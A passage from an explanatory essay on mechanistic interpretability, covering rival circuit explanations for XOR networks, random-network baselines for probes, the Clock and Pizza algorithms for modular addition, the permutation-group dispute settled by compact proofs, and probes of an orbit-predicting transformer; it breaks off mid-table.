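These totals overstate the disagreement. In the hand-built network, treating Q's low value as "on" makes Q a NAND gate, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. The first formula then becomes "(a or b) and (a nand b)", which is the same explanation in different notation. Each unit that can be flipped this way doubles the number of formulas, so ten such units would turn one explanation into 1,024 formulas. Unnecessary units also inflate the number of circuits. Six of the 16 possible subsets of P, Q, R and S compute XOR, but four of the six would still do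 so with fewer units.

Two explanations are real rivals if they predict different results for some experiment. The AND and NAND versions always predict the same results, so they are not rivals. The P-and-Q and R-and-S explanations are, because someone who believes the first will expect the network to fail when P and Q are switched off, and it won't. So 45,543 is an upper limit on the number of real rivals among the interpretations found. But they are not all redescriptions, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits remained in the XOR study even after selection for both accuracy and minimal size.

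### Stricter tests

Sparsity, the preference for the smallest explanation, rules out the padded circuits but leaves a tie between P-and-Q and R-and-S, which have two units each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a more general point with a simpler system, in which two internal units, A and B, each copy a single input X, and the output is "A or B". Either unit alone is enough to produce the output. Exchanging A and B leaves the system unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can single one out.

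Experiments on the units can show which explanation is right. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the system outputs 1. The explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that includes only A. Only the explanation with both units predicts every result. When at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, more experiments can only narrow the set of remaining candidates.

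Swaps are experiments of this kind, and they show that both formulas misdescribe the hand-built network. If we run it on 01 but copy in the value of P from a run on 00, the first formula predicts an output of 0, since "a or b" is now false. The network still outputs 1 because S is active. A similar swap of S rules out the second formula. IIA is therefore a more demanding standard than circuit error, which may partly explain why Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings rather than tens of thousands. Even so, 159 mappings are far from a unique explanation. It was easy to see which experiments would separate A from B, but in a large network, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments will reveal them.

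A successful swap can also mislead. Researchers often swap a *subspace*, one or more directions in the space of activations, because a network may spread a quantity over many units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), describe how this can create an illusion. Suppose that one activation, u, is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network uses u. Another activation, v, affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. A researcher swaps the direction that combines u and v equally, from a run with the feature into a run without it. This changes (u, v) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes as if the feature had been transferred, because the swap has pushed v to a value it never takes in normal use. The researcher concludes that this direction carries the feature, although u has no effect on the output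 and v normally carries no information. Networks with many dimensions are likely to contain such pairs.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply. They showed that explanations most people would accept as correct can also count as illusions under this definition, and they attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and his co-authors trained and evaluated their method. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether a direction that includes a normally idle component can still be part of a genuine mechanism. If it can, the definition rejects some valid explanations, but a high IIA is still not enough without checking what each component does in ordinary runs.

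Méloux and colleagues also consider requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria at once, as one proposed interpretability framework does. For example, it might have to predict behaviour, hold up under swaps and remain accurate on new inputs. An explanation would then be less likely to pass by chance, but more than one could still pass.

### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for positive results that arise by chance.

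The equivalent in interpretability is to analyse a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and still get an explanation. The paper collects examples of this from many methods. Méloux and colleagues found multiple incompatible explanations for random networks as well as trained ones. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that existing methods for testing causal alignment can, in general, produce explanations of random networks. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem.

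The paper's own experiments concern probes, and they compare each probe's score with its scores on randomised copies of the same network. If B random copies are tested, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. In the first experiment, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. The gap did widen in later layers. When probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies, because much of the information was already in the numbers that represent each word at the input.

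The third experiment had a more positive result. Earlier researchers had reported that a place's latitude and longitude can be predicted from a language model's activations when it reads the place's name, which suggests that the model has something like a map. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the input representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the inputs passed through randomised layers. Locations were easier to predict from the trained layers than from the randomised ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. Training had added some spatial structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

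A test against random networks can show that an explanation reflects something the network learned. It cannot show that the explanation is the only one that fits, so the paper also restates interpretability as a problem of statistical inference. An explanation, e, becomes a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain unit were set to 1. The researcher must choose which explanations to allow, how often each question, q, counts, and how to measure the error, D, in an answer. The explanation's overall error is then the average

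L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q).

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest L, ignoring differences that researchers agree are unimportant, such as the one between the AND and NAND versions above. IIA fits this scheme because it equals 1 − L when the questions are swaps and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

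More data will not necessarily help. If two explanations predict the same result for every test of a given kind, running more tests of that kind won't separate them. The paper distinguishes two sources of the problem. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes, and requires limits on the explanations allowed. Overdetermination occurs when several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour, as in the hand-built network, and requires different tests, usually more targeted experiments. When several explanations still tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the system with units A and B, before any experiments on the units, the correct report would be that either pathway suffices.

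Under the restatement, a researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers can see the choice. This modest gain is useful in a field where a single high score is often the only evidence given for an explanation.

### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic standard under which an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. This adds control to the standard that Li and colleagues applied to the parentheses networks.

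This position is reasonable as long as the rival explanations give the same answer for whatever they are used for. Either formula perfectly predicts the output of the hand-built network, but neither is enough for removing its ability to compute XOR, because switching off one circuit leaves the other running. Similarly, ablating an apparently important component of a language model can leave its behaviour unchanged because other components compensate. McGrath and colleagues named this the *hydra effect* in 2023. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous capability needs to know about every sufficient pathway, and finding one accurate circuit does not rule out others.

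Rival explanations can also make different predictions on new inputs. XOR has no new inputs, so it is an unusually safe case for a pragmatist. In other cases, the pragmatic defence needs evidence from the conditions in which people intend to rely on the explanation.

### Larger networks and the cost of searching

It is unclear how well the XOR counts predict the number of valid explanations in large networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on handwritten digits, so the problem also occurs outside logic gates. In experiments, the number of explanations rose with network width and fell with the number of tasks learned. Language models are much wider than the XOR network and also learn many more tasks, so these effects would oppose each other. Both trends come from networks far smaller than a language model, so extrapolating from them would be guesswork.

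There is more direct evidence that the problem exists at that scale, though not of how severe it is. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* says that researchers may find several distinct circuits for the same language-model behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits. It treats this as another instance of the Rashomon effect.

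Nobody can settle the matter by checking every subset of units, because a network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, around 10³⁰. A cleverer search might avoid checking them all, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proved that many versions of circuit discovery are *NP-hard* or harder. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Many versions remain hard when the network is restricted, for example to a few layers. In many versions, it is also hard to guarantee an approximate answer or to count the circuits.

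These results concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions, they rule out an efficient method that is certain to succeed on every network, but they don't show that the networks people actually train are among the hard ones. Computers routinely solve large practical cases of other NP-hard problems because those cases have structure that the worst ones lack, and training may give networks helpful structure too. A simple circuit may also exist even if it is hard to find. But the results do give reason to doubt that a good circuit found by a fast method is the best one.

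*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a fast method called CircuitLasso. The computation it needs grows with roughly the square of the number of locations it examines and the square of the number of activations at each. Its speed doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network.

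Adolfi and colleagues show that some less demanding problems are easy, including certain searches for a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit it cannot do without. A simple procedure is to remove units one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then put the last one back. In the hand-built network, removing S, R and then Q, and putting Q back, leaves P and Q as the circuit. Removing P, Q and then R, and putting R back, leaves R and S. The procedure is quick and always finds a correct circuit, but which one it finds depends on the order in which the researcher removes the units.

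### The case that networks contain explanations

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their realist view of networks the *Explanatory View Hypothesis*. They argue that the world has regularities, that training data inherits them, and that a network can generalise to unseen data only to the extent that its internal structure captures them. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of that structure its *ur-explanation*, and they hold that each network has only one.

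This leads them to a stricter standard of faithfulness than circuit error. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. By this standard, P-and-Q does not fully explain the hand-built network because it omits two active units. Some of the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network might fail for the same reason.

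Ayonrinde and Jaburi address how anyone would know that an explanation matches the ur-explanation by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. According to this argument, the success of scientific theories would be miraculous if they were not at least approximately true. They infer that a network that predicts new data well has probably captured something real about the world, and that a researcher's explanation that predicts the network's activations well, and holds up under interventions, has probably captured something real about the network.

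The first step is plausible, but the XOR results weaken the second. Success is good evidence of truth only if false explanations rarely succeed. When 159 mappings get a perfect score on a test of interventions, it is no miracle for a false explanation to pass. A defender could reply that XOR is a poor test of the hypothesis, which concerns networks that generalise, because a network that has seen all four possible inputs has nothing left to generalise to. A defender could also demand a match at every layer, which IIA alone does not require. Both replies have some force, but the uniqueness of the ur-explanation would still have to be shown for particular networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that even a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

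The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person depends on their existing concepts and on what the explanation is for. Shortening a full trace of a network's arithmetic into something usable means deciding what to leave out, and people with different purposes will decide differently. A network could therefore have one ur-explanation and many good human explanations.

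For Ayonrinde and Jaburi's programme to succeed, people must also be able to understand the ur-explanation. A network might rely on what they call *alien concepts*, which matter to its computation but which no human could understand. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that rules this out. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, within some class of complexity, given enough time and suitable tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Such explanations could exist and still be hard to find, so the conjecture is compatible with the hardness results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form or define the class of complexity. They do say that a convincing case against even the weak form should lead interpretability researchers to consider working on something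 else.

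## Modular addition: one small network, several published algorithms

Interpretability researchers have studied modular addition even more closely than XOR. It works like adding hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

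A memorised table and modular addition both fit the training pairs, and the network moved from the table to addition. A computer can easily confirm this final rule by checking all 12,769 pairs. As with XOR, it remains an open question which algorithm the network uses to compute it.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers on a circle, an algorithm that later researchers named the *Clock*. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then combines the coordinates of the two inputs:

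cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On an ordinary clock face, p is 12, k is 1 and each step is 30°. The number 8 sits at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 sits at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°, where the number 2 sits. Adding the angles gives the same point, since 240° + 180° = 420°, which is 60° past a full turn.

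A single frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but it leaves almost no margin for error. With p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998, whichever frequency is used. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

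The evidence for the Clock came from several parts of the network. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the stored coordinates, and only five of those mattered later in the network. The cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the real scores with the formula's lowered the error on test pairs. Removing the five key frequencies made the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

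Nanda and colleagues could then follow the algorithm as it formed. They repeatedly measured how well the network did using only the five key frequencies, and this measure improved steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came late, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. The role of weight decay is less certain. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a small network on 80% of the pairs without weight decay, and it still generalised. They attribute grokking mainly to symmetries in the task, such as a + b = b + a.

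### Averaging points

The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do because it multiplies its weights by the information it gathers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) set the attention weights to a constant, so that attention could only add the two inputs. The network still learned the task, with p = 59, and they named its algorithm the *Pizza*.

The Pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two points. The average is

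cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The bracket is a point at half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front depends on how far apart the inputs are. The network then doubles the angle, which gives each candidate c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 8 + 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), which has direction 210° and length 0.87. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. Doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. The average for 1 + 1, for example, is at 30°, directly opposite 210°. The averages for all pairs that sum to 2 lie on one line through the centre, and the points nearest that line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

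| Sum modulo 12 | Angles | Clock: add the angles | Pizza: average the points | Pizza: double the angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 60°, so 2 | 210°, length 0.87 | 60°, so 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 60°, so 2 | 30°, length 1 | 60°, so 2 |
| 8 + 2 | 240°, 60° | 300°, so 10 | the centre, length 0 | no answer |
| 1 + 7 | 30°, 210° | 240°, so 8 | the centre, length 0 | no answer |

A network can approximately double an angle t without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The hidden units in these networks apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Two such units can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For 8 + 6, the simplest version of this method gives about 63° instead of 60°, but the closest answer is still 2.

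The last two rows of the table show the Pizza's weakness. When the inputs lie opposite each other, their average is the centre of the circle, whatever the correct answer is. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but some come close. Inputs that differ by 26 have an average of length 0.03 at frequency 17, which is nearly useless, but 0.53 at frequency 3. The network Zhong and colleagues examined used frequencies 17, 3 and 44, so it could use one frequency where another failed.

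They tested this by deleting everything except one circle from the stored coordinates. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for the differences between inputs at which the Pizza should fail. When three circles were kept, accuracy was 91.4%. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. By contrast, a network with ordinary learned attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

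To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with mixtures of constant and learned attention. Mostly constant attention led to the Pizza and mostly learned attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they used the Clock. The researchers think this is because extra width strengthens the ordinary layers, which handle absolute values well, more than it strengthens attention. An engineer who changes a network's width may therefore change its algorithm without seeing any difference in its answers.

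Neither algorithm describes most of the networks in the study. Among the networks that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had clearly circular coordinates. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements for later work.

### Inside the hidden layer

Neither account explained how the network's layer of 512 hidden units turned its inputs into outputs. Researchers knew what entered the layer and what came out, and they had run every possible input through it to confirm that it doubles angles.

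Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the units do this in networks with constant attention. Most units respond to a single frequency, and each has its own offset angle, φ, on the input side. On the output side, its offset is almost exactly 2φ. Apart from the factor for the distance between the inputs, a unit contributes roughly

ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ)

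to the score of candidate c. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. The exact area, with φ running from −π to π, is

(2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the required score. In the main network they studied, the units' total differed from the exact area by only 3% to 5%.

Yip and colleagues also proved an upper bound on this error without running every input. The bound was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, far above the actual error. They take any bound below 100% as a sign that the explanation captures something about the layer.

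They also resolved a puzzle. The overall scores of these supposed Pizza networks fit the Clock formula better, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The reason is that most units also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

When the inputs are nearly opposite, w(a − b) is close to 180° and −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so the extra term raises the correct answer's score where the Pizza is weakest. These networks average points as the Pizza does, but their outputs look like the Clock's. Keeping only one circle would remove the extra term, which probably explains why the Pizza formula fit so well in the earlier experiment.

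### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory that breaks a calculation into smaller ones. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. Modulo 3, the sum is 2 + 0 = 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Modulo 4, the sum is 0 + 2 = 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number on both lists.

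Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers with the same remainder. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, so this method does not work for it. McCracken and colleagues found that hidden units instead respond to *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such set. Different frequencies put the numbers in different orders, so a few frequencies are enough to leave one answer.

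The number of frequencies needed should then grow only with the logarithm of p. By their theorem, five random frequencies for p = 59, or thirteen for p = 1,000,000, are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. The number of frequencies in their trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically. One known exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no learned coordinates, which uses every available frequency.

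McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm, meaning a strategy that different programs can carry out in different ways. It describes the Clock and the Pizza at a higher level without showing that either is wrong. It is a substantive claim, since a memorised table would not fit it and the number of frequencies could have grown much faster. But it leaves out details that matter in some experiments. For example, the Pizza predicts that a network reduced to one circle will fail on nearly opposite inputs and the Clock predicts that it won't, but the abstract algorithm predicts neither.

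*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, a December 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, does contradict earlier work. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim that networks with learned attention also average points. They re-examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of the Pizza and the other as an example of the Clock. For each network, they took the hidden units that share a frequency and plotted their combined input for every pair (a, b). In both networks the points filled a disc, as averages do. They would have lain on a circle if attention had already added the angles.

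They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Whether attention was learned or constant, hidden units tended to respond most strongly when a and b were equal or close, as one would expect if the network averages them. The exception was a design that receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together. Its points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. The torus can be flattened into the disc, so the researchers regard the two shapes as one family. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

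This corrects Zhong and colleagues' claim that the attention step adds the angles. It less clearly corrects Nanda and colleagues, whose claim that attention and the hidden layer together compute the angle sum could be true even if the hidden layer receives a disc. The two groups do disagree on a narrower point, because Nanda and colleagues described some attention heads as already multiplying waves together.

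The claim "does not occur naturally" is also stronger than the evidence supports. The 2025 networks were trained on 90% of the pairs with very weak weight decay, while Nanda and colleagues used 30% and strong weight decay. Zhong and colleagues tested the two published networks and found that they behaved differently, so a shared disc at one stage cannot be the whole explanation.

### The dispute over permutations

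These disagreements bear on the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, what researchers learn from one network should help them understand others. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested it in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Their main example used the 120 ways of rearranging five items. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must name the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as performing both.

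They concluded that the network uses matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. For each candidate c, it then multiplies this matrix by the matrix for the reverse of c and takes the trace of the result, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c equals ab, because ab and the reverse of c then cancel out. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

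Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same design and reached a different conclusion. They found that hidden units track cosets, which here are sets such as "all rearrangements that move item 1 to position 5". In a unit tracking this set, the contributions from a and b cancel when ab belongs to it. Twenty-five such sets, one for each combination of item and position, are enough to identify any rearrangement. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a simple part that tracks whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

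The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they can rank the candidate answers identically. For the representation the networks learned most often, apart from the odd-or-even one, the trace is the number of items left in place, minus one. Combining ab with the reverse of c leaves an item in place exactly when ab and c send the same item to the same position, and each such match is a shared coset. If ab and c agree on three of the five items, for example, they share 3 cosets and the trace is 2. The trace is one less than the number of shared cosets for every candidate c, so both methods produce the same ranking. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link of this kind and argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well.

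In one of their experiments on the network's parts, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value. The coset account predicts that this should help, because in that account the network relies on whether a unit's input is zero, and ReLU makes negative inputs indistinguishable from zero. The average error measure fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

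### Proofs as a test of explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had each observed something real, but neither had explained the whole computation. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how ReLU units could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had described a condition on the units that many sets of weights would satisfy, including some that give wrong answers.

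The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices only swap among themselves. For rearrangements of four items, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For five items, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and a complete circuit needs 25 hidden units, one for each ordered pair of vectors. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's response to an input has this structure exactly when it has both properties the earlier papers described.

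The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The less common one needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 units.

To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method tries to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. Running the network on every input gives the exact share but is slow, and a good explanation should allow a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favours the method because it assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

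For the permutation networks, a program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the margin between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score in that network. Under the new explanation, this margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so checking one pair is enough. The program then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must be right. A false explanation makes the possible difference large, so it weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

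Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for all of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and took about a third as long as checking every input. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these departed from the explanation, for example because some of the necessary pairs of vectors were missing. All 100 networks had both of the properties from the earlier papers, so without the attempted proofs the researchers might not have noticed that they had misunderstood half of the networks.

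So the dispute is settled for about half of these networks. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. When experiments on a network's parts support an explanation, that support is also weak. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and the results pointed in the same direction. The original results therefore did little to confirm the coset account, though different results could have refuted it.

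Strong guarantees are also harder to prove from longer explanations. Gross and colleagues studied 151 networks that pick the largest of four numbers, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Checking every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that used some knowledge of the mechanism needed about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95% accuracy. One that relied on more of the explanation needed about 2²¹ but guaranteed only 70%. The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume that small unexplained deviations combine in the worst possible way, and the effect grows with each additional part of the network.

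### What full reverse engineering cost

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described their network as fully reverse-engineered. Nobody explained the hidden layer of a closely related network until almost two years later, and at the end of 2025 researchers were still disputing what attention contributes. The work did produce knowledge that researchers could not have gained by testing the network's answers. It showed that the algorithm formed before accuracy improved, and it let researchers predict which sums would fail when they removed part of the network.

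The results support a weak version of the universality hypothesis. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks shared a general strategy, but which representations a network learned, how many, and in what order could vary with the random seed. Frequencies vary in the same way in modular addition. An explanation of one network is therefore a good guide to what to look for in another, but researchers still have to check each network.

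Researchers also had to know the right mathematics in advance. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found only a mixture of all frequencies, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, reordered the numbers so that multiplication becomes addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them adds the exponents to give 3⁵, which is 5. After a similar reordering modulo 113, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 hidden units each responded mainly to one frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network had looked disorganised only because researchers had analysed it with the numbers in the wrong order, and for most tasks nobody knows the right order.

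Checking every pair of rearrangements takes about two seconds, so nobody needed an explanation to trust these networks. Explanations would be more useful for networks with too many inputs to check, but unexplained deviations can also build up most in those networks.

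## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without Newton's law

Researchers could check the modular addition networks on every possible input. Nobody can do that for planetary motion, where two famous theories also predict the same orbits. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

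F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Kepler's geometry is enough to predict where a planet will be next year. Newton's law also covers much that Kepler's does not, such as tides and the pull of one planet on another.

A network that predicts orbits well might have learned either theory, or neither. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one such network has a Newtonian *world model*, an internal representation of the state and laws of the system that produced the network's data.

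The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave each bin its own *token*, the unit in which a transformer reads its input. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

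### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues studied what the network learned during *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained network further on a new task, usually with much less data. If the first round of training organised the network around certain quantities, it should generalise sensibly from a few examples of a new task that depends on them. They call this test an *inductive bias probe*. They used it instead of searching the activations for Newton's law, because probing activations cannot show which quantities a network uses.

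It is easiest to follow in a simpler setting that they also studied. A counter moves along a line of five positions, and the network reads a list of moves. The *state* is the position where the counter ends up, so "right, right, left" and "right" lead to the same state. The probe has four steps:

1. Assign 0 or 1 to each position at random, and label 100 lists of moves accordingly.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples.
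3. Record the copy's outputs on other lists of moves.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

A network *respects* state if lists that end at the same position get the same output. It *distinguishes* state if lists that end at different positions often get different outputs. Both conditions are necessary because a network that always outputs 1 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing it. On scales where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, respectively.

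The transformer was more likely to confuse two positions if the same moves were legal from both, as with the three middle positions. Predicting legal moves does not require telling those three apart. Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency in networks trained on the board game Othello.

For a planet, the state consists of six numbers: two coordinates for its position relative to the star, two for its velocity, and the two masses. The new tasks were random weighted sums of these numbers. Since the outputs now vary continuously, the probe measures how far apart the predictions f(x) and f(x′) for two inputs are:

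d(x, x′) = average over the fine-tuned copies of (f(x) − f(x′))².

It then compares these distances with those of an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state. The two sets would have matched if the network had extrapolated from the Newtonian state, but they did not. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

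### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested the network more directly by fine-tuning it to predict the force itself. They first gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated systems to predict only the strength of the force, and looked for a formula that described its predictions.

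The search method, *symbolic regression*, looks for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The user chooses the formula's building blocks and maximum length. The program generates candidate formulas, scores them for accuracy and brevity, alters the best ones and tries again. Suppose the force is 36, 9 and 4 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. The formula 36/r gives 36, 18 and 12, while 36/r² gives all three values, so the program keeps the second. This is explicit selection. Researchers can apply symbolic regression to a network's outputs to get a formula that approximates the network's rule.

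The search could combine addition, multiplication, inverse, sine, cosine and exponential in formulas of up to 20 symbols. Newton's law needs eight, not counting its constant. Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies, and on an oracle that estimated each force from the two training cases with the most similar true states.

| Source of the predictions | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
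|---|---|
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
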